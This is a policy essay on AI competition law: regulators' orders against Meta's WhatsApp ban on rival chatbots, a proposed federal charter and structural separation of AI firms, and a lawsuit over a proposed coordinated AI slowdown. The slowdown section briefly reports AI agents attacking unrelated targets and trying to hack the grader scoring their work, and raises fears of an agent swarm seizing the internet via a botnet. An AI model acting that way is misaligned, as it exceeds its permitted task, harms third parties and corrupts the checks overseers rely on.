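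Luzia and Zapia said that most of their users in Brazil reached them through WhatsApp. One reason may be that Brazilian phone companies offer plans that don't count WhatsApp towards a customer's data allowance. On those plans, asking a chatbot a question in WhatsApp doesn't use up any of the allowance, but asking it in the chatbot's own app does.

Meta brought its assistant, Meta AI, to Brazilian WhatsApp users in October 2024. On October 15, 2025, it changed the interface's terms to ban companies for which AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" offered, which Meta would decide at its "sole discretion". The new terms still let an airline use a chatbot to rebook passengers, but didn't let OpenAI offer ChatGPT. The ban applied immediately to new developers and from January 15, 2026 to existing ones.

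### Italy: from tying to exclusion

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, had already opened a case against Meta in July 2025 over tying, in which a dominant company makes people who want one product take another as well. It was concerned that Meta had pre-installed Meta AI in WhatsApp (AGCM, 2025). By November, according to the AGCM, Meta had also added an "Ask" button to the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" option to the menu for forwarding messages.

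The authority extended the case to the new terms on November 25, and on December 22 it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

A February 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court had made the exclusion case much easier to bring. European courts traditionally made a dominant company share a facility only if rivals could not do without it, and a chatbot with its own website and app would probably have failed that test. The ruling concerned Google's refusal to let another company's electric-car charging app run on Android Auto, its car dashboard system. The court held that the strict test does not apply to a platform whose owner developed it "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition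 Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that Meta's ban is a refusal of this kind. In the United States, where *Trinko* leaves monopolists mostly free to choose whom they deal with, Luzia would have a much weaker case.

Meta complied by exempting users with Italian phone numbers from the ban. It then announced that it would charge AI developers for messages in Italy, at a reported rate of about five euro cents each.

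### Brazil: the fee breaks the order

Luzia and Zapia complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, on November 21, 2025. On January 12, 2026, three days before the ban took full effect, CADE's investigators suspended it and set a fine of 250,000 reais (about $50,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta persuaded a federal court to put the order on hold. The court reversed itself on March 3, and CADE's tribunal then upheld the order unanimously.

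Meta let the chatbots return but classified their messages as marketing, for which it charges. In April CADE ruled that this violated the order and that the daily fine should run until Meta complied fully. CADE links the fee to constructive refusal to deal, which means offering terms so bad that they amount to a refusal. Meta argued that the order had only forbidden excluding chatbots, and that its fee was commercially reasonable and consistent with other platforms.

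In their January order, CADE's investigators had also barred any new terms that could "even indirectly" have similar effects, so CADE could treat the fee as a breach without opening a new case.

### The European Commission's order

The European Commission opened its own investigation on December 4, 2025, and at first left Italy to the Italian authority. The complaints came from the developer of an assistant called Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish company, according to GDN Online. On February 9, 2026, the Commission sent Meta formal charges and said it intended to order Meta to give rivals access to WhatsApp. On March 4, Meta offered to readmit rivals across Europe for a fee. In April, the Commission replied with further charges and extended its case to Italy.

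On June 9, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 15, 2025. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes Meta's earlier ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. The Commission considers Meta's later fee "in practice equivalent to the previous access ban". These findings are provisional, and the Commission has not yet ruled on whether Meta broke the law.

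The order lasts until that ruling, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to competition commissioner Teresa Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue, plus a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day of delay. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the daily penalty could reach $27 million, more than 500 times the Brazilian one.

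Meta challenged the order at the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, but an appeal does not automatically suspend an order. The Commission published its full decision on October 20, and its main investigation was still open as of December 5, 2026.

### Why the authorities didn't wait

All three authorities used interim measures, temporary orders that protect competition while an investigation continues. To impose them, the Commission must show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Brazilian law requires evidence of a violation and a risk that delay would cause harm.

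Authorities rarely use this power. CADE granted 26 of the 80 requests for interim measures in its records. The Commission had used its current power only once before, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. In 2001, a court suspended an order that the Commission had issued against the data company IMS Health under an earlier version of the power (Houthoff, *A rare show of force*, 2026).

Gomes cites a rule of thumb from Juliette Caminade, who wrote about interim measures for the OECD. An authority should act when the irreparable harm it expects from doing nothing exceeds the irreparable harm it expects from acting wrongly. If p is the probability that the conduct is illegal, H is the harm from leaving an illegal ban in place, and C is the harm from suspending a legal one, the authority should act when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. If H is 10 and C is 2, it should act whenever p is above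 one in six. The formula alone would justify orders in many cases the authority expects to lose, which is a good reason for the law to require a visible infringement as well.

H was probably larger than C here. If Meta wins, it will have carried some messages for free and can start charging again. If Luzia had lost most of its users and closed, a ruling in its favour in 2029 would not have brought it back. Habits also form quickly in a new market. If someone's usual assistant disappears in January and they see an "Ask" button in WhatsApp's search bar, they may have no reason to look for the old one three years later. Ribera warned that the market "could have tipped" by the end of the investigation, but this is a prediction, and the Commission's public statements include no measure of how quickly users settle on one assistant.

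### Meta's defence

Meta told CADE that chatbots were overloading WhatsApp with unexpected demand and that their users needed constant support. It pointed to three outages but gave no technical evidence that chatbots had caused them. It had also given existing developers three months' notice, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. After the Italian order, WhatsApp kept running in Italy with no reported damage. Meta's argument is weak on this evidence, and even a real overload would justify limiting traffic before banning Meta AI's rivals.

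Meta's argument about the purpose of the interface is better. It says it built the interface for businesses serving their customers. The prices support this, since nobody designing it for chatbots would have made their messages free. Gomes replied that Meta had itself encouraged outside developers to offer AI services in its apps, and quoted a statement to that effect by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. This undermines the case for a ban, but it doesn't commit Meta to free service forever. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that when the Commission imposed its order, Meta complained that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay.

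Meta also said that developers could reach users in other ways, including app stores, websites and partnerships with device makers. It denied that WhatsApp was "a key distribution channel for these chatbots", as quoted in Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals*. This is surely right for ChatGPT, which became the most popular chatbot mainly through its own app and website, but it is less convincing for Luzia and Zapia. Meta gave CADE figures meant to show that both had built large audiences in their own apps. Gomes said CADE could assess the figures only after collecting data from the whole market, and that it could revise the order if WhatsApp turned out to matter less.

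The Commission rejected Meta's arguments about load, need and fees, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission could have answered part of the complaint about OpenAI by reserving free access for small developers, who needed it most. That would have required defining "small" and perhaps setting a separate price for everyone else, which would have slowed an order whose main advantage was speed.

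### Setting a price

The Italian order came 10 weeks after Meta published its new terms, the Brazilian order after 13 weeks and the European order after 34. The US search case against Google took almost five years to produce a remedy. The WhatsApp orders were quick partly because they only required Meta to go back to what it had been doing, so the authorities did not have to work out a fair price, as they would for a permanent access remedy.

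At five cents a message, a user who gets 20 replies a day costs the developer about €30 a month. Few people pay that much for a chatbot, and many pay nothing.

Making Meta AI pay the same fee would not help, because an equal fee can still drive out a rival that is just as efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival earns 1 cent from each reply and spends 0.6 cents on computing. With a fee of 5 cents, it loses 4.6 cents on each reply. Meta AI, with the same revenue and computing costs, would also show a loss of 4.6 cents, but WhatsApp would collect the 5-cent fee, so Meta as a whole would still make 0.4 cents before the cost of delivery.

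A fee based on cost would avoid this. If delivering a reply costs WhatsApp 0.1 cents and Meta may charge only that, the rival keeps 0.3 cents and Meta carries no unpaid traffic. But a regulator would need Meta's accounts to find the cost, and would have to decide how much of WhatsApp's general running costs to charge to chatbots. The Android Auto ruling leaves room for such a fee, since it lets a platform's owner ask for appropriate payment when it has to develop something new for a rival. A price of zero is reasonable as a stopgap but harder to defend for three years, because it gives developers no reason to limit their traffic.

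### A technical standard and a supervisor

The WhatsApp orders also needed no new technical standard, because chatbots had already been using the interface. Opening features that rivals have never had takes much more work, as the Android case shows. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must open 11 Android features to competing AI services under the Digital Markets Act. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* points out that some of these features are open only to developers who pass a certification scheme that Google runs, which gives Google some discretion over its rivals.

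An order to restore the old terms gives rivals only the access they had before. Luzia returns to a user's list of chats, while Meta AI keeps its buttons in the search bar and the forwarding menu. Meta can keep adding such features during the investigation, so rivals could fall behind even if it fully complies with the order. The Italian tying case was aimed at this advantage, but the access orders don't address it.

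Meta's switch from banning rivals to charging them a fee shows why access remedies need continuing supervision. The Commission took three months to respond with an order, and its provisional view was that rivals remained shut out in practice during that time. Meta could next limit how many messages a chatbot may send, or take longer to approve new developers. A final order would work better with a clause like CADE's against indirect exclusion, and with someone who can rule on complaints within weeks.

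Separating Meta AI from WhatsApp would remove the motive for much of this conduct. An independent WhatsApp would gain from offering several popular assistants, though it might still charge them a monopoly price or sell one an exclusive place. Judge Mehta's order forbids Google from making that sort of exclusive deal for Gemini. Separation would also have come far too late for developers due to lose access on January 15.

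## The National AI Charter Act framework and other proposals to separate AI firms

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, wants Congress to order the separation that courts and competition authorities have avoided. She published her National AI Charter Act on October 1, 2026, as a framework for legislation and has not yet introduced a bill.

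### What a charter would require

The National AI Charter Act framework would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), a press release from Jayapal's office. The framework combines a charter modeled on the national bank charter with the kind of testing that the government requires for nuclear materials.

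Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's terms. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also prohibit interlocking boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals. A company that used its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face a further separation order.

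The safety duties are just as broad. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order companies to shut systems down. Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Jayapal adds in *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), an opinion article in The Capitol Forum, that the charter would ban models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction.

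Jayapal puts these measures in one law because she thinks the harms of AI have common causes in market structure, surveillance and the profit motive. She may be right, but the measures don't depend on each other. Inspectors could test Gemini even if Google kept its cloud business, and Congress could break up Google without requiring tests of its models.

AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and the rest would need approval from a new National AI Charter Authority. All would need reapproval every ten years. The $1 billion threshold is low for an industry in which Nvidia agreed to pay almost $13 billion for Hugging Face. American states once passed a separate act for each new corporation, but they moved to general incorporation laws in the nineteenth century, partly because the old system invited bribery and favouritism. A lab seeking renewal of its charter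 would have a strong incentive to please the politicians voting on it, and large labs can afford more lobbyists than small ones. An expert authority that applied published criteria to companies of every size would reduce this danger.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. The framework's effect on the industry depends almost entirely on how those two gaps are filled.

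### The arguments behind separation

The main intellectual source is Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), written before she chaired the FTC. The article starts with companies that run a marketplace and also sell in it. Such a company competes with businesses that cannot reach customers without it. It can rank their products below its own, and it can see which products sell and copy them. As a result, investors stop funding start-ups in what venture capitalists call the "kill zone" around the largest platforms.

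Khan argues that American antitrust law no longer deals with this. After *Trinko*, a refusal to deal rarely breaks the law, and a plaintiff who complains of copying has to prove an effect on innovation that is hard to measure. She cites a study of cases in which courts weigh a practice's benefits against its harms. It found that courts dismissed 97% of these cases at the first stage because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition.

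Finally, Khan doubts that agencies can supervise conduct orders. Comcast broke the conditions of its merger with NBC. When Google bought the flight-search company ITA, the government told it to keep rivals' data separate, and nobody outside knows whether it did. Khan concludes that removing the motive for misconduct works better, either by keeping the platform out of the market that depends on it or by making it operate there through a separate affiliate.

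Khan limits this remedy to platforms that are bottlenecks. The platform must be a gatekeeper whose dominance is likely to last, and the businesses that depend on it must have no real substitute. She would bar it only from markets where it competes with those businesses.

Law professors Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that parts of the industry resemble public utilities because they supply an essential input, cost a great deal to build and get cheaper per customer as they grow. A few companies therefore tend to dominate, they argue, and ordinary antitrust cases come only after the harm. They propose setting rules in advance, above all one separating cloud computing from the layers that depend on it. Separation is attractive because it is simple to enforce, since any company in the forbidden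 business has broken the rule.

The third source, *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali 2025), includes a sample bill that would give cloud providers 12 months to leave the business of AI models, AI applications and finished software. The bill has the definitions that Jayapal's framework lacks, so it is the better text for judging whether a law can distinguish cloud services from those businesses.

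Khan's test supports some parts of the charter framework much better than others. Google handles about 90% of searches, so a rule against its owning both Search and a leading AI model fits her theory well. A rule for cloud providers fits less well because, although the market is concentrated, a large lab can avoid any single provider. Ramzanali puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at 31% at the end of 2024, Microsoft's at 24% and Google's at 11%. Their combined 66% is about the same as the share of the top three American broadband providers or airlines.

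The ban on taking part in search also seems to restrict the wrong companies. It would keep every AI company from entering search, including those that might take customers from Google, whereas Khan would stop a dominant search engine from entering markets that depend on it. Judge Mehta's order gives Google's data only to companies with a plan to compete in or with the search market. If OpenAI were chartered and obeyed the ban, it might have to abandon the plan that qualifies it for that data.

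### Lessons from railways and banks

Legislators have imposed such separations before, and companies have found loopholes. The 1906 railway rule exempted timber and anything a railway needed for its own operations. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could still haul coal from a mining company in which it merely owned shares. Later rulings narrowed this allowance, but for several years a railway could keep its interest in coal by holding it through another company.

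Banking law had a similar problem with the word "principally." The 1933 Act barred banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in securities. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let bank affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from otherwise forbidden securities business, and it raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in 1999.

The bank holding company law of 1956 has lasted better. It treats 25% of a company's voting shares as control, and normally lets a bank's parent hold no more than 5% of a non-financial company's votes. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they are harder to reinterpret than the word "principally". If an AI law referred only to "infrastructure or systems", regulators and judges would have to set the thresholds themselves.

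### Six companies under the framework

In response to a question on December 1, 2026, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). The table applies the same rule to five other companies, based on a plain reading of the published terms.

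| Company | The choice | Other ties at risk | Hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS and Trainium, or Nova | Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI; perhaps its shops | Does reselling other companies' models count as owning an AI system? |
| Google | Google Cloud and TPUs, or Gemini | Shares in Anthropic; Search and YouTube if it keeps Gemini | May Search show answers from an outside model? |
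| Microsoft | Azure, or MAI | Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral; Bing and LinkedIn if it keeps MAI | Is a licence to OpenAI's models a form of ownership? |
| SpaceX | Colossus, or Grok and Cursor | X if it keeps Grok | Which other businesses may an AI company own? |
| OpenAI | Its models, without its own infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia as shareholders | Is ChatGPT's web search a search business? |
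| Anthropic | Its models, as now | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as shareholders | When does a long computing contract amount to ownership? |

Amazon would probably give up its Nova AI models to keep AWS, which earned about 60% of the company's operating income in the year to March 2025, according to Ramzanali's calculation. But nobody has defined "AI company". If the term includes cloud companies, the ban on retail would apply to AWS too, and Amazon would have to separate its cloud business from its retail business. That would be one of the largest break-ups in American history.

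Google would lose the most. If it kept Gemini, it would have to give up its cloud, its chips, Search and YouTube. If it kept the cloud, it would need another company's model for the AI answers in Search. Jayapal might object to that arrangement too, because she wants to stop companies from building AI into widely used internet platforms, and a rule about who owns a model wouldn't prevent that.

Microsoft could comply by dropping MAI and selling its OpenAI shares. It would still hold a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, which it could use to run Copilot. OpenAI would gain an independent shareholder base, but Microsoft would keep much of what it wanted from the partnership.

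In theory, SpaceX is the firm that could be split most cleanly. Colossus already has an outside customer, Anthropic, so an independent owner would start with some business. Grok's developer would rent computing capacity at Colossus, where SpaceX trained the model, and would lose X, through which Grok reaches many of its users.

OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their main businesses but lose shareholders. They could also no longer build their own data centres, which is one way for a lab to stop depending on Amazon or Microsoft.

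### Where the line blurs

Chips illustrate the difficulty. If a chip design counts as infrastructure, OpenAI would have to drop its project with Broadcom and buy from Nvidia, which had 80% to 95% of the AI chip market in 2023, by Sitaraman and Narechania's estimate. A separation rule would then protect the most powerful company in the supply chain. An exception for chips that a lab designs for its own use would avoid this, much as the 1906 law let railways haul goods they needed for their own operations.

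Data centres raise the same issue on a larger scale. Ramzanali's bill exempts private clouds, which a company runs only for itself, because they are common and don't put the owner in competition with its customers. Meta could therefore keep both its data centres and its models under his bill, but Jayapal's framework would make it choose between them, and also between its models and Facebook.

But the exemption could encourage companies to stop renting computing capacity to other AI firms. SpaceX would have been exempt when it used Colossus only for Grok, but the rule would cover it now that it rents capacity to Anthropic. If Congress passed the bill, SpaceX could regain the exemption by ending the leases, which would leave Anthropic with less computing capacity. Google earns too much from its cloud customers to do this, but a company with only one or two customers might. Congress could reduce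 the problem by applying the rule only to companies above a certain share of the rental market.

Leases are harder still. A lab might rent a whole data centre for five years, roughly the useful life of its chips, and owe the rent whether or not it uses them. The landlord holds the title, but the lab decides what runs on the machines and bears the loss if they become obsolete. Few economists would see much difference between this and ownership. Ignoring such leases would give every integrated company a way to avoid the law, but banning them would deprive labs of the contracts that persuade anyone to build data centres for them. A sensible test would look at who the landlord is, because a lease from an independent owner creates no conflict of interest, however long it runs.

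The framework's ban on cross-shareholdings is at least clear on minority stakes. Ramzanali's bill sets the threshold for control at 25% of a company's shares, profits, assets or board seats. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has probably fallen below 25% since the end of 2025, but this did not change the two companies' conflict of interest. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are well below 25%.

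The bill therefore adds a second test, which covers any investor with access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. FTC staff found that one cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. The test would cover that company whatever the size of its stake, and it would cover a cloud company with no shares if the contract supplied the same figures. This is the best-drafted provision in any of these proposals because it depends on what the shares and contracts allow.

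However, the same bill is far too broad elsewhere. It would bar a cloud company from owning any line of business that "utilizes" an AI model, except to improve the cloud's own operations. Amazon's shops use AI to recommend products, and almost any large business now uses AI in some way. Read literally, the bill would make a cloud company sell nearly all its other businesses. That may be the intention, since Ramzanali discusses AWS as a standalone company, but it goes well beyond separating cloud companies from AI labs.

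Sitaraman and Narechania are right that a separation rule is simple to enforce once everyone knows which businesses it covers. But Congress has to define those businesses first, and writing the definitions brings back much of the difficulty that separation removes from enforcement.

### The economic case for acting

Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton's argument about market power in AI gives the strongest reason not to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that an employer pays a worker $30 an hour for a task that AI could do at a cost of $5. If several labs compete, the price of the AI falls towards $5, so the employer saves about $25 by replacing the worker, and competition among employers passes much of this on to customers. If one lab controls the market, it can charge $29, and the employer still replaces the worker but saves only $1. The worker loses the job in both cases, but under monopoly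 consumer prices barely fall.

In this example, nobody would pay $29 for AI to do work that a person does for $20, so the monopoly price protects some jobs for a while. More competition could therefore speed up the displacement of workers. This is still a poor reason to tolerate a monopoly, since the gain from automating the other jobs goes to the lab's shareholders.

The argument supports competition among labs, but separation helps only if integrated owners are keeping competitors out. The case for it therefore depends on evidence of such foreclosure. Splitting Google Cloud from Gemini, for example, would not change the number of leading models. Separating layers could also raise prices, because each firm would add its own markup, and it would not directly affect what Nvidia charges.

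There is some evidence for the theory that cloud companies favour AI developers they have ties to. Ramzanali cites the FTC's study, which describes a cloud company that put a start-up behind a large AI partner in the queue for scarce chips, though a supplier might favour its largest customer even without such ties. He also observed in September 2025 that the big clouds offered the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as built-in services only where the cloud company had a financial stake in the developer.

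The facts behind that second piece of evidence have since changed. OpenAI and Anthropic can now both sell their models through all three big clouds, but Microsoft has also bought shares in Anthropic, and Amazon in OpenAI. Cloud companies may expect shares in return for access, or they may just like to invest in companies whose products they sell. A ban on cross-shareholdings would help show which explanation is right, because it would not affect the sales contracts.

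### Efficiency, capital and China

The oldest objection to separation is that integration makes products cheaper and better. *Does Antitrust Have Digital Blind Spots*, a law review article, criticizes reformers for seldom fully considering the benefits of the practices they want to ban. This is a fair criticism of the charter framework, whose published summary does not estimate the cost of separation. Google can design a chip and a model together, while a separate chip company would have less reason to adapt the next TPU to Gemini.

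Still, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier while renting most of their computing. Anthropic's engineers have also worked closely with Amazon on chips, although the two companies have no common parent. Integration is therefore useful but not necessary for building a leading model. Contracts can provide part of the benefit, though they would probably work less well than common ownership when plans have to change quickly.

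The second objection is that labs need the integrated companies' money, and here the evidence favours the opponents. Amazon and Nvidia supplied 73% of the money in OpenAI's 2026 funding round, and a ban on cross-shareholdings would have stopped both investments. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds might not have filled a gap that large on similar terms.

The effect on AI labs, though, depends on whether a law covers existing shares or new ones. If Amazon sells its Anthropic stock to a pension fund, Anthropic keeps the money Amazon paid for it. But Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company, so a rushed sale could lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. A deadline of several years would limit this effect. A ban on new investment would hurt labs more, especially young ones, because they can't yet sell shares to the public. Ramzanali's 12-month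 deadline looks too short for either a sale or a ban.

Shareholders in the integrated companies might lose less than they fear. Ramzanali notes that investors have argued for years that AWS would be worth more as a separate company, partly because some customers dislike renting from a competitor. If Amazon distributed AWS shares to its own shareholders, they would still own both businesses. The two companies would initially have the same owners, so the ban on shared directors and staff would matter.

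The third objection is that separation would help China compete. Alibaba has a cloud business, designs chips and trains the Qwen models, and an American separation law would not split it. If integration is a real advantage, American firms would lose it and Alibaba would not. But DeepSeek built leading Chinese models without a large cloud business, and China's main handicap has been its supply of advanced chips, which an American separation law wouldn't increase. Ramzanali argues the reverse, that an inefficient cloud market itself weakens American AI.

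The risk of losing ground to Chinese labs is greatest during the transition. Splitting Google Cloud from Gemini would occupy some of the people who understand both, perhaps for years, while Chinese labs continued their work. A charter requirement would also be hard to apply to open models. The government could refuse Alibaba permission to do business in the United States, but anyone with a copy of one of its Qwen models could still run it.

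None of these objections rules out every form of separation. The capital argument is a good reason to phase in a ban on shareholdings, and the efficiency argument is a good reason to exempt in-house chips. Both arguments are stronger against a law that forces every split at once. Separation could also affect safety work, because the integrated companies fund much of it.

### Milder rules

Non-discrimination duties would let Amazon keep both AWS and Nova but require it to treat Anthropic as it treats itself. Sitaraman and Narechania offer this as an alternative to separation, with public, uniform prices so that a cloud company can't evade the duty by charging rivals too much. A detailed version in Ramzanali's bill would ban cloud companies from favouring affiliates when chips are scarce, charging customers to move their data out, or using customers' private information to plan competing products.

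The same list bans discounts for committed spending, and that ban could do harm. Anthropic's minimum payments tie it to Amazon and Google, but they also reduce the double markup and give those companies a reason to build data centres. A rule that allowed only a simple hourly price could make AI more expensive. It would be safer to limit the length of such commitments, or to let a lab resell computing it no longer needs.

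Equal treatment is also hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily tell favouritism from a real shortage. The duties on data charges and private information are easier to police and would be worth having even without separation.

Ring-fencing goes further by putting the cloud business in a subsidiary with its own board, staff and accounts. Since 2019, the largest British banks have had to keep ordinary deposits in a legally separate part of the group. BT's Openreach is another working example. Amazon and Google could build on their existing structures, since AWS and Google Cloud each have a chief executive and separately reported revenue.

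A ring-fence works well against leaks of confidential information, the problem the FTC documented best, but less well against foreclosure, because the parent company still profits when a rival lab fails. It is also much easier to undo than a sale. For cloud companies with their own labs, it seems the best first step, with a sale as the fallback if the ring-fence fails.

Someone would have to supervise any separation. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, favour a specialist regulator. Both saw the limits of general enforcement while in government. A specialist agency could employ engineers and settle a complaint in weeks, where a court would take years. The usual worry is that the industry will capture the agency, and this risk is serious because companies can pay its staff many times their government salaries.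 Jayapal's Charter Authority would be a specialist regulator, funded by charter fees and advised by state attorneys general from both parties. Congress could create it without the rest of her framework.

Gail Slater, the former antitrust chief, argues for keeping AI open. This approach is appealing because officials don't have to decide which company should own what. They can protect new labs' access to computing and customers' ability to switch providers, and let the industry's structure develop from there. The approach works best where switching is already possible, as with open models, and helps less when a lab's software runs only on one company's chips.

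Sitaraman and Narechania also propose a public option, a government cloud that would rent out computing at a set price alongside private clouds. This would help a start-up that needs a few hundred chips for a month, while the other remedies would do little for it. The government would have to buy its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else, so for the first few years it would partly be moving scarce computing from one user to another.

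### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Jayapal sits on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust. Hearings are therefore likely, but a law is less so.

The last attempt to separate large technology firms by law is discouraging. In 2021, after a 16-month investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, members of the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust panel announced five bills with support from both parties (Representative Jayapal's office, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Release Anti-Monopoly Agenda*, 2021). Jayapal's bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would have stopped the largest platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. The committee approved it by 21 votes to 20, but it never reached a vote of the full House, even though Democrats held Congress and the White House.

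The president is now a Republican, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Some Republicans have supported separation, notably through a bill to split up large companies' online advertising businesses, but the charter framework combines it with union seats on boards, a tax on data profits and federal approval of new models. Few Republicans who might vote to split up Google's ad business will vote for all of these measures.

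There are also alternatives to the framework. Dayen (2026), in *Organized Money*, describes ideas before Congress in October 2026 that ranged from a ban on superintelligence to self-regulation like that of some financial firms. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would give the public part ownership of the companies without changing their structure.

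A more conventional rival is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. These companies would have to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits, but would not need approval before releasing a model, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies build AI, whereas Jayapal's framework would leave state laws in force.

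The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said this draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. With Democrats in the majority, such objections will carry more weight, and the next draft will probably be stricter on safety and less restrictive of state laws. It could borrow parts of the charter framework, such as testing before release or the chief safety officer.

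Full separation of infrastructure from AI systems is very unlikely to become law before the next president takes office in 2029. Narrower rules have a better chance, especially free transfer of data between clouds and a duty not to use customers' secrets, because they do not require a break-up and American cloud companies will already have to make switching easier in Europe. Supporters of full separation could usefully spend the next two years turning the framework into a bill with definitions, so that Amazon, Anthropic and other companies could tell how it would classify them.

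## The 2026 proposal for AI firms to slow down together

Supporters of separation want AI companies to compete harder. In September 2026, however, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that rival labs coordinate to develop AI more slowly, and the heads of three of those labs welcomed the idea. Four customers sued six days after the proposal. Agreements between rivals fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which is stricter than the rules on monopolies in section 2.

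### From a staff statement to a lawsuit

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

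In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

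He wants companies to keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

The plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whether or not its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

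Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging". He wrote that the US government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to take part in the labs' discussions.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, backed the call for a slowdown the same day, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). So did Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind. Two days later, Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said the company had been talking with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

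Customers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on September 18. They want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They say that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and triple damages.

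Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own words, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, but they object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

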